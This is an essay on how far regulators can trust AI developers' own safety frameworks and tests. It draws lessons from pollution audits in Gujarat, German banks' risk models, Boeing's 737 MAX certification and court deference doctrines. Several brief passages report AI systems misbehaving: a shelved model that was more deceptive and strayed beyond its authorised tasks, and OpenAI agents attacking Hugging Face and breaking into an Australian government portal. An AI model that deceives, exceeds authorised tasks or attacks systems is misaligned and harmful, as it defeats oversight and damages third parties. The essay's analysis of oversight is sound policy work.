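No study has measured whether safety frameworks reduce harm from AI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI checked only what the frameworks commit companies to. They scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

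Anthropic scored highest, with 34%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice they found anywhere among the 12:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practices of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
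| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The gap is widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies could improve this without a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a senior executive responsible for risk. In risk analysis, however, even the best practices combined reach only 28%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

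Most of the frameworks barely covered how companies would find dangers they hadn't already thought of. The companies concentrated on familiar dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" without setting a measurable limit. Most left major decisions, including whether to pause development, to their own discretion with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several judged their own risk partly by comparison with competitors, so if every developer lowered its standards a little, each could still say it was no worse than the rest.

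A regulator can't read these scores as measurements of safety. The researchers checked whether a framework included each commitment, not how good the commitment was, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Their benchmark also came from earlier work by SaferAI's staff, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with SaferAI about what a framework should contain. A developer with excellent engineers and a vague document could be safer than one with weak engineers and a precise document. But vagueness matters a great deal under a law like California's, because a developer that promises only to consider a measure can decide against it without breaking the promise.

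Stelling and colleagues think the frameworks are more useful to companies developing their own risk management than to outsiders trying to hold those companies to account. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation, and that companies often made it hard to tell a sensible update from a retreat.

### When a promise becomes expensive

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a weaker one. According to Time magazine, the company promised to delay development only if it both considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

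Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. That may be true, but the same argument applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors, although a pause was a more distant prospect then. The revision that gave Anthropic more freedom to act also introduced the periodic risk reports, which gave outsiders more information.

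A regulator that had relied mainly on the original wording, and had perhaps supervised Anthropic less closely because of it, would have lost that assurance when the wording changed. SB 53 gave California no power to refuse the change. Some would say that an honest revision is still better than a promise the company had no intention of keeping, and it is certainly easier to regulate.

OpenAI provides the best recent example of an internal process stopping a release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

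OpenAI gave up a planned release of a flagship model, even though doing so was expensive and no law required it. Someone ran tests that the model could fail, and managers accepted the results, which wouldn't have happened if staff had signed off on the tests without running them.

It is harder to know why they accepted it. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and another incident would have badly damaged the company. The attack may have led the people in charge to take the tests more seriously, in which case the process worked because an outcome had frightened them. Outsiders also can't tell whether a written rule obliged OpenAI to shelve the model or whether its managers used their judgment. If they used their judgment, different managers under more pressure could decide differently next time without breaking any rule that a regulator could enforce.

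## How self-interest has distorted reviews in other industries

AI developers and the auditors they hire both gain from a favourable review. Nobody has measured how much this distorts AI safety reviews, but researchers have measured similar distortion in pollution audits in India and in German banks' estimates of their own risks. Congressional investigators also spent 18 months studying how Boeing and its regulator certified the 737 MAX.

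### Auditors who needed the work

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all thought the results were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and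 analysing all the samples at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably weren't taking them all.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that seemed to need an audit, and for two years put a random half of them under new rules:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
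| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who pays | The factory, at whatever price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which measure a random 20% of readings again without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

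Near the end, the colleges also took measurements that the auditors weren't expecting at some factories under the usual system. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in chimney gas, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors had also put 73% of the factories at 75% to 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. An auditor who invents a reading has some reason to choose one just under the limit, because a narrow pass probably attracts less attention than a spotless result.

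Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the usual system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more violations at factories assigned to it at random than at factories that had hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come from the new system attracting more honest people.

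Six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

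Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when pollution was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was just above the limit.

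### Banks that rated their own loans

A bank's capital is the money from its owners that absorbs losses before anyone else has to pay. Under the international rules known as Basel II, which took effect in 2007, a bank needs more capital for riskier loans:

capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan to a company usually has a risk weight of 100%, so a €100 loan requires €8 of capital. But a bank could instead use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. An estimate of 0.38% gives a risk weight of about 65%, and an estimate of 0.54% gives about 76%:

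€100 × 0.65 × 0.08 = €5.20

€100 × 0.76 × 0.08 = €6.08

A bank could therefore lend more with the same capital if its model made borrowers look safer.

German supervisors examined each of these models before a bank could use it to set its capital, required at least three years of internal use, and delayed approval if the model did badly. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its predictions didn't match actual defaults. This process was more demanding than any that AI developers currently face.

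Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared predicted with actual defaults on large corporate loans from 2008 to 2012 at the 45 German banks that had adopted the new approach. The approved models predicted that 1.8% of borrowers would default within a year, on average, but between 2.1% and 3.0% did. The predictions were too low in every year.

A financial crisis could explain some of that, since models built on past data tend to underestimate defaults in a downturn. But the banks moved their loans to the new approach gradually, as supervisors approved each model, so for several years they also had loans under the standard approach. They estimated default probabilities for those loans too, but these estimates didn't affect how much capital they needed. The estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

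Some companies had borrowed from two banks, one with an approved model for the loan and one still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower at the bank with the approved model, where they affected capital requirements.

The bias was largest where it saved the most capital. Risk weights rise steeply at very low default probabilities, so slightly lowering an estimate in that range saves a lot of capital. The table divides the loans under approved models into four equal groups.

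| Predicted chance of default | Actual defaults compared with predictions | Capital per €100 unsecured, using predictions | Capital per €100 unsecured, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Banks with little spare capital gave lower estimates of default risk than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed, in total, about €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates.

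The banks charged higher interest on loans under the approved models, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier. This is evidence against a more innocent explanation, that a bank's predictions turn out too optimistic because it offers the best terms to borrowers its model happens to overrate, and so tends to win their business. But the researchers had to infer the interest rates, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

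Supervisors missed the bias partly because they checked one model at a time. Suppose a bank has 200 loans in the safest group, where the models predicted a default rate of 0.06% and the real rate was 0.53%. If defaults are independent, the bank will have at most one default in about 71% of years. A single default would be weak evidence of a problem, since it would happen in about 11% of years even if the model were right. The error becomes obvious only when someone combines the results of many banks.

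The bias was also concentrated in loans that banks made after the reform. Supervisors would probably have noticed if a bank had suddenly cut its risk estimates for existing customers. The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default, so a supervisor who tested only how well a model ranked borrowers would have been impressed, even though the model underestimated the overall risk.

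### Boeing employees doing the regulator's work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Good Morning America explains that the FAA delegates part of this work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress required. At Boeing, the company's own employees did the delegated work on the FAA's behalf.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. Less than five months later, another false reading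 set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Boeing made several assumptions that nobody with the power to stop the aircraft successfully challenged. It didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, and it assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS could deal with a false activation. According to ASIS International, federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Relying on one sensor might seem acceptable if they always did, because a false activation would then be only a nuisance. But one of Boeing's test pilots had found a scenario with a 10-second response time "catastrophic", and Boeing didn't give the FAA that result.

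The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which the committee thought Boeing had captured. It finds that the aircraft's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it. The Boeing unit that acted for the FAA could have caught the flaws during design, but it failed to act on concerns people had raised. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts.

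Boeing was rushing the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, the A320neo. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this pressure among the committee's five main factors, along with the conflict of interest faced by Boeing employees who represented the FAA. An employee who insisted on a redesign would have delayed Boeing's most important product.

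Both Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault. This seems right, because both crashes began with the same malfunction and so were unlikely to be a coincidence.

The rules also didn't ensure that crews learned from a near miss. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS had pushed down the nose of the same aircraft. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain reported some of the warnings after landing but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know about them.

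Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and it is hard to tell from one aircraft how much delegation was to blame. Poor maintenance may have contributed to the Lion Air crash, since a mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair turned out to show a different aircraft. FAA engineers might also have missed the danger if they had done all the work themselves, because Boeing was withholding evidence. A more independent reviewer helps less if the company can still decide what the reviewer sees, so the committee argued for a duty to disclose results like the test pilot's.

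### Which remedies worked

Only the Gujarat study tested remedies directly, and it tested them as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the remedies depend on one another. An auditor who receives a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money. Re-checks are less effective if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. And a randomly chosen auditor can't do the work properly if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling.

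There is some evidence for two of the parts. When the researchers began to pay for accuracy at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. This wasn't a randomised comparison, but the timing suggests that the payments had an effect. Auditing firms also reported more accurately on factories under the usual system after the colleges had re-checked one of the firm's clients in that group, apparently because the firms realised they could be re-checked again.

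Random re-checks are efficient because the auditor doesn't know which readings to be careful about. If each reading has a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who falsifies ten of them escapes entirely with a probability of:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300. They measured its effects over only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors.

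India has since adopted part of the package nationally. Under audit rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, auditors will get their assignments at random, and an official's findings override an auditor's if the two conflict. But the rules also list audits assigned by a project's owner as part of an auditor's work, so it isn't clear how many audits will be randomly assigned. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and if factories can still negotiate them, the Gujarat results may not carry over.

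Researchers exposed the German banks by comparing the banks' predicted defaults with actual defaults. The banks were already required to make this comparison every year. Unlike the banks, the researchers weren't trying to save capital, and they could look at all 45 banks together. Their data came from the German central bank's credit register, so the authorities already had the information they needed to do the same.

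A regulator could also rely less on the firm's own estimates. The same banks made fairly accurate predictions when their capital requirements didn't depend on them. Behn and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, and they favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. But simple rules can also encourage riskier lending, as the older Basel rules did by treating many safe and risky loans alike. The later Basel III rules still let banks use their own models but limit how much the models can reduce their capital requirements.

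### What insiders know

Defenders of self-review can find support in the same evidence, because the people inside these companies knew the most about the risks. German banks' models could distinguish good borrowers from bad, and the interest rates the banks charged suggest that their staff understood the risks better than the reported estimates indicated. At Boeing, before the crashes, a company test pilot discovered how dangerous MCAS could be. An outside reviewer who ignored such people would do a worse job, and a regulator that tried to replace them would need a staff it couldn't afford.

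It is harder to tell whether reputation and the fear of lawsuits can make insiders report what they know. Reputation seems to have some effect, since there is some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even under Gujarat's usual system. It should also matter more in an industry with only a few auditors, because each has more future business to lose. But Duflo and colleagues point to the American credit-rating agencies, which were few and well known and still gave unreliable ratings before the financial crisis. They cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side and issued the ratings.

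Boeing had as much to lose as almost any company. The MAX was its best-selling aircraft, and Lion Air alone had placed a $22 billion order, mostly for MAXs. The prospect of lawsuits and lost sales didn't prevent the crashes, but it may have prevented other flaws that nobody heard about. Flying became much safer in the two decades before the crashes, when manufacturers' employees were already doing some of the FAA's work. The head of the FAA told Congress that the certification system "is not broken". One disaster can't show whether delegating certification work to manufacturers does more harm than good.

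The banks are a less favourable test of liability, because deposit insurance and the expectation of a bailout pass some of the losses from bad loans to other people. The losses that owners do bear should encourage honest estimates. The evidence from Gujarat and Germany is harder to dismiss as a few bad examples, because the studies covered nearly every eligible factory in two regions and every German bank that used the new approach.

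Like the German banks, AI developers produce risk estimates that help to determine how freely they can operate, and like Gujarat's factories, they usually choose who checks them. California's new rules for AI auditors mostly cover registration and conflicts of interest, and similar safeguards failed in Gujarat while the factories still hired the auditors. A regulator could copy the more effective measures from these industries by paying evaluators from a common fund, repeating a random sample of a developer's tests without warning, and comparing its forecasts of common misbehaviour with its models' later behaviour. It could also require developers to hand over unfavourable test results. Assigning evaluators at random would help less than it did in Gujarat, because frontier AI has so few developers and qualified evaluators. The larger difference is that AI risks are harder to measure. The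 engineering colleges could measure pollution with the same equipment as the auditors, and enough borrowers default each year to expose a biased forecast. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring a model's tendency to deceive, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal bias in time.

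## When courts defer to another body's procedure

A regulator that can't measure a developer's bias could still ask whether the developer's procedure deserves trust. Judges have faced this question for much longer than AI regulators have, because they review decisions by agencies, parliaments, company boards and employers. Judges can't remake every decision, and they usually know less about the subject than the body that made it, so courts have developed tests for when a good procedure is a reason to leave a decision alone. Some of these tests are demanding, but in employment cases judges came to accept procedures that barely worked.

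### Agencies that have to give reasons

Seven men at a meat-packing plant in Fort Worth, Texas, worked ordinary days and then stayed at or near the plant several nights a week in case of fire. They sued for about $77,000 in overtime, damages and legal fees. Two courts rejected the claim, holding that waiting for an alarm wasn't work. The federal official who enforced the overtime law thought it was work, except when the men were eating or sleeping.

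In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co* (1944), the US Supreme Court said that an agency official's opinion didn't bind courts and deserved weight only to the extent that it was persuasive. The Court thought judges should consider "the thoroughness evident in its consideration, the validity of its reasoning" and its consistency over time.

Forty years later, in the *Chevron* case, the Court went further and told judges to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable. *United States v. Mead* (2001) narrowed that rule. Customs officials had let the Mead company import its day planners duty-free, then reclassified them as bound diaries, which carried a 4% tariff. At the time, 46 customs offices were issuing 10,000 to 15,000 such rulings a year without asking for public comment, and other importers couldn't rely on them. The Court held that *Chevron* deference usually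 required a more formal procedure that encourages "fairness and deliberation". Judges could still give the customs ruling weight under *Skidmore* if its reasoning was good.

Courts can reject a decision made through a formal procedure if the reasons for it don't fit the evidence. In 1981 the American road safety agency scrapped a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It had once expected the rule to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. But carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with belts that drivers could detach, and the agency now doubted that these would help much. It held public hearings and invited written comments before deciding, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) because it had never considered requiring airbags without the seat belt option. Under *State Farm*, an agency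 must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. Its decision fails if it ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case brought by fishing businesses that objected to paying for federal observers on their boats, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. *Skidmore* seems to have survived. Legal Planet's *After Loper, It's Skidmore All the Way* (2024) argues that the Court endorsed it as the proper approach, and McGinnis and Pillari (2026) cite a January 2025 federal appeals court ruling that the framework hadn't changed.

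*Loper Bright* also did not change *State Farm*. Judges still give agencies leeway on questions of fact and policy, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to defer substantially to an agency's environmental review of a planned railway in Utah. Courts therefore give an agency's expertise much more weight in deciding what the evidence shows than in deciding what the law requires.

*Deference Realities* (2026) recounts how the Court in *Loper Bright* described a much older practice of respecting an agency's reading of a statute, especially if the agency had adopted it soon after the statute passed and had kept to it. That emphasis on consistency would be useful for AI. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking its own safety framework, the company relied on a reading it had given in the safety report for the disputed model. By the older standard, that reading would deserve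 less weight than one OpenAI had published with the framework.

### Parliaments that looked at the question

The European Court of Human Rights hears claims that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It leaves national authorities some room for judgment, called the margin of appreciation. Over the past two decades, it has increasingly widened this margin for states that considered the rights at stake before they acted.

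In *Hirst v. the United kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of John Hirst, who was serving a life sentence for manslaughter and had challenged Britain's ban on voting by almost all convicted prisoners, about 48,000 people by the government's count. The government wanted the court to defer to Parliament's judgment, but the judges found no evidence that Parliament had ever weighed the competing interests or asked whether a blanket ban was proportionate. A cross-party conference had unanimously supported the ban in 1968, but Parliament hadn't substantively debated whether modern penal policy and human rights standards still justified it. The British court that heard Hirst's claim hadn't assessed the ban either, because it thought the matter was for Parliament.

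Eight years later Britain won a case about television advertising. The campaign group Animal Defenders International wanted to broadcast an advertisement that compared a caged primate with a four-year-old girl in chains. British law bans paid political advertising on television and radio so that rich groups can't dominate public debate. The Strasbourg court had ruled against a very similar Swiss ban in 2001, in a case brought by another animal welfare group. But it upheld the British ban by nine votes to eight in *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* in April 2013.

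The majority gave "considerable weight" to how closely Britain had examined the ban. After the Swiss ruling, two parliamentary committees, the television regulator and the Electoral Commission all considered the ban and favoured keeping it. The government explained its reasons repeatedly and disclosed its legal advice. Parliament then passed the law without a dissenting vote, and two British courts studied it in detail. The majority also reasoned that the ban covered only paid advertisements on television and radio, that the group could advertise elsewhere, and that European states disagreed about how to regulate political advertising.

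Five of the dissenting judges objected that careful debate about a ban doesn't make it lawful. This ban kept the group's advertisement off the air however long politicians had debated it. The judges also couldn't see how nearly the same ban could be unnecessary in a democracy like Switzerland and necessary in Britain.

It is unclear how much the procedure affected the outcome in either case. In *Hirst*, the Court also held that the voting ban fell outside any acceptable margin, "however wide that margin might be", so a proper debate might not have saved it. British MPs did debate prisoner voting in 2011 and backed the ban by 234 votes to 22, but the Court still found a violation in 2014. Britain had more success in *Hora v. UK* in 2025. According to Sales (2025), in *The Past and the Future of the European Court of Human Rights*, the Court allowed a wide margin because the authorities had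 changed their administrative practice to accommodate prisoners' rights, though Parliament hadn't changed the law.

Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, defends this way of reviewing decisions. A state that wants more freedom has a reason to apply the case law of the European Court of Human Rights at home, which should protect more people than that court's occasional rulings would. The same incentive could work on AI developers if good safety work brought them lighter supervision.

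But deferring to procedure also rewards the appearance of careful deliberation. In *Process-based review in the 'age of subsidiarity'*, a speech to the Court, de Londras (2024) warned that long parliamentary discussion or "performative engagement" with its case law shouldn't be enough. She wants judges to ask whether the national authorities applied the Convention accurately and in good faith, and then, whatever the answer, whether the result was acceptable. A legislature could hold hearings for months, record every objection, and still strip an unpopular minority of its rights. *Procedural Rationality Review after Animal Defenders International* (2019) adds that a parliamentary majority can hide the influence of special interests.

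Prisoners are the clearest example. The UK Human Rights Blog reported in 2013 that Lady Hale, a judge in a later British case, saw a logical flaw in letting Parliament decide whether prisoners could vote, because only people who already had the vote had elected it.

Courts defer to parliaments because parliaments represent people and can gather evidence. *Procedural Rationality Review* suggests that when a court can't judge the result itself, it can at least check whether those reasons hold in the particular case, which seems to me the most sensible use for this kind of review. The European Court of Human Rights did this in *Ognevenko v. Russia*, where it ruled for a train driver who lost his job after a strike. Russian legislators had banned railway workers from striking without explaining why, assessing the risks of lifting the ban, or considering a less drastic rule, such as a minimum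 service during strikes.

### Directors with something to gain

Most of America's largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts make much of the country's company law. Their business judgment rule presumes that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. A judge then won't ask whether the decision was wise. Courts defer because investors want directors to take some risks, and because judges who know how a decision turned out would be prone to outcome bias.

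The business judgment rule protects directors only if they informed themselves before deciding. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for $55 a share, nearly 50% above its recent market price. They decided at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without reading the agreement or seeing any study of the company's value. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent, even though the price looked good.

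A conflict of interest removes the protection of the business judgment rule, and a judge then examines whether the deal was fair, but independent approval can restore the protection. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), a company owned by the financier Ronald Perelman held 43% of M&F Worldwide and wanted to buy the rest, so it would gain from a low price. It promised at the start to buy only if a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders both agreed. The committee hired its own advisers and got the price raised from $24 to $25 a share, and about 65% of the other shares voted in favour. The court applied the business judgment rule because the committee could refuse and the shareholders were well informed.

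Delaware has since made this protection easier to obtain. In 2024 its Supreme Court confirmed that controlling shareholders needed both kinds of approval in other conflicted deals too, but in March 2025 the legislature reversed much of that decision. Under the new statute, SB 21, a controlling shareholder still needs both approvals to buy out the other shareholders, but only one for most other deals. The statute also makes it harder for shareholders to challenge a director's independence if a listed company's board has found the director independent under stock exchange rules. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the statute in early 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*.

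A conflicted party in Delaware still can't win the courts' deference by approving its own deal, but it now needs approval from fewer people. The legislature made this change after Tesla and other companies reincorporated in other states. Governments that compete for AI developers could come under similar pressure to accept weaker reviews.

### Employers with a policy on paper

American laws against discrimination at work don't tell employers which procedures to adopt. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies, opening equal opportunity offices, and setting up formal evaluations and complaints procedures. Some of these worked, particularly those that set concrete goals and made someone responsible for meeting them. Others were symbolic compliance, meaning they showed attention to the law without changing how managers treated people.

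In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere existence of an employer's procedures that the employer hadn't discriminated.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) gives more detail on the same opinions. Trained law students looked for 45 kinds of policy, office or practice in each opinion. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge treated a procedure as a sign of fairness without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. An opinion that gave the procedure even minimal scrutiny didn't count as deferring.

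| Courts | Earlier opinions with deference | Later opinions with deference |
|---|---|---|
| Federal trial courts | 20% to 30% in the 1970s and 1980s | Over 35% by 1999 |
| Federal appeals courts | None before 1980 | Almost 30% by the mid-1990s |

Some judges required little of an employer's policy. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy told her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

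Deference went together with defeat for the employee. In Krieger and colleagues' statistical model, each procedure to which a judge deferred multiplied the odds of an employee winning anything by about 0.33. Take an employee who would otherwise have had a 43% chance, which was the average in the sample:

odds before = 0.43 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.75

odds after = 0.75 × 0.33 ≈ 0.25

chance after = 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20%

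The same calculation gives about 19% for cases in which the judge examined the procedure and found it adequate. An employer therefore gained almost as much from a procedure nobody had checked as from one that had passed.

Krieger and colleagues had only the written opinions, so they can't rule out that judges decided for the employer first and cited the procedures afterwards. The link between citing the procedures and ruling for the employer was strongest among liberal judges, so conservative judges looking for an excuse don't explain it. The link also held in cases where employers had asked to win without a trial, when the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. The data end in 1999 and leave out disputes that never reached a written opinion, so they can't show how common the problem is now.

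The most worrying finding for AI, from the earlier study by Edelman and colleagues, is that judges deferred most when the employee had little power, and when the case depended on something they couldn't observe, such as a manager's intentions. A regulator can't directly observe whether a model has hidden aims either, so it may be tempted to decide it is enough that the developer has a procedure for finding out, especially if every other developer has a similar one.

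Employers also helped to define what compliance meant. They adopted procedures, lawyers advised that these offered protection, and judges eventually agreed. AI developers are already writing the frameworks that California enforces. If auditors certify those frameworks and courts treat the certificates as evidence of care, developers could also help to define compliance, even if no one has decided that their frameworks are good enough.

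### Who bears the risk

People harmed by a bad decision don't always have a say in it, and this affects how much deference the decision deserves.

| Who decides | Who mainly bears a mistake | What say they have beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| An agency | The public and the firms it regulates | They can usually comment on a proposed rule, and often sue over it |
| A parliament | Everyone under its laws | Most adults can vote, but some of those affected can't |
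| Company directors | Shareholders | They chose to invest, can vote and can often sell |
| An employer | Its employees | They can complain, often through a procedure the employer designed |
| An AI developer | Its users, and people who never used its models | Users can choose another product, but the others have almost no say |

Public procedures earn deference partly because the losers had a chance to object. Sales cites the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who describes liberal democracy as letting the majority decide after the minority has been heard. A developer's internal review can be just as long and careful without including anyone who might object. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested the agents that attacked it.

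The business judgment rule suits AI developers poorly for the same reason. Shareholders who dislike how much risk a company takes can sell their shares or spread their money across many companies, but nobody can sell or diversify away the risk of a pandemic.

The Boeing litigation shows how narrow the business judgment rule's protection is. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety before the two 737 MAX crashes. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing because the claim was for harm to the company. The families of those killed had to sue separately under other laws, and the rule gave Boeing no defence in those cases.

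Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must therefore consider the public and the people the company's conduct affects, as well as shareholders. This should make it easier for directors to put safety ahead of profit. But the statute lets only shareholders with a large enough stake enforce this duty, and courts give wide latitude to directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest.

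An AI developer resembles the employers more than it resembles a parliament or an agency, because it designs the procedure, gains from a favourable result, and makes decisions whose effects fall mostly on others. Delaware's judges look more closely when the decision-maker stands to gain, even though the people affected chose to invest. An AI developer has that conflict whenever it decides whether to release a profitable model. Outside evaluators usually can't stop a release, whereas the committee in the M&F Worldwide case could have stopped the sale.

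Public bodies don't represent everyone their decisions affect, as defenders of deference can point out. Australians couldn't vote for the California legislators who wrote SB 53, yet an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and future generations can't vote anywhere. These gaps are a good reason for public regulators to consult more widely, but they don't give developers a better claim to decide for the people regulators leave out.

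### Expertise without authority

The best reply is that expertise and care are valuable whoever supplies them. If a developer's engineers have tested a model thoroughly and reasoned well, their conclusions are more likely to be true, and a regulator that ignored them because they came from a company would make worse decisions. *Skidmore* supports this reply. The official had adopted his policies without a trial in which anyone argued against them, but the Supreme Court said this "does not mean that they are not entitled to respect". He had experience, and his reasons could be good even if nobody had contested them.

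I think the reply is right about evidence. A regulator can learn from a developer, just as a court can learn from an expert witness paid by one side. The reply also explains why the judges went wrong in the employment cases, which is that they credited employers with care that nobody had checked. *Skidmore* would have required them to look at how a procedure worked before giving it any weight.

But *Skidmore* only partly supports deferring to developers, because the official in that case had no money at stake in the firemen's overtime. A developer has money at stake in its own safety assessments, and the German banks showed that skilled people can produce biased estimates when their employer gains from them. A developer's reasoning therefore deserves somewhat less weight than equally good reasoning from a disinterested official, unless the regulator can check the evidence behind it.

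Expertise also can't settle how much risk other people should bear. A virologist may be the best judge of whether a model's answers would help someone make a pathogen, but knowing about viruses isn't enough to decide whether the public should accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of that happening in return for cheaper software or faster medical research.

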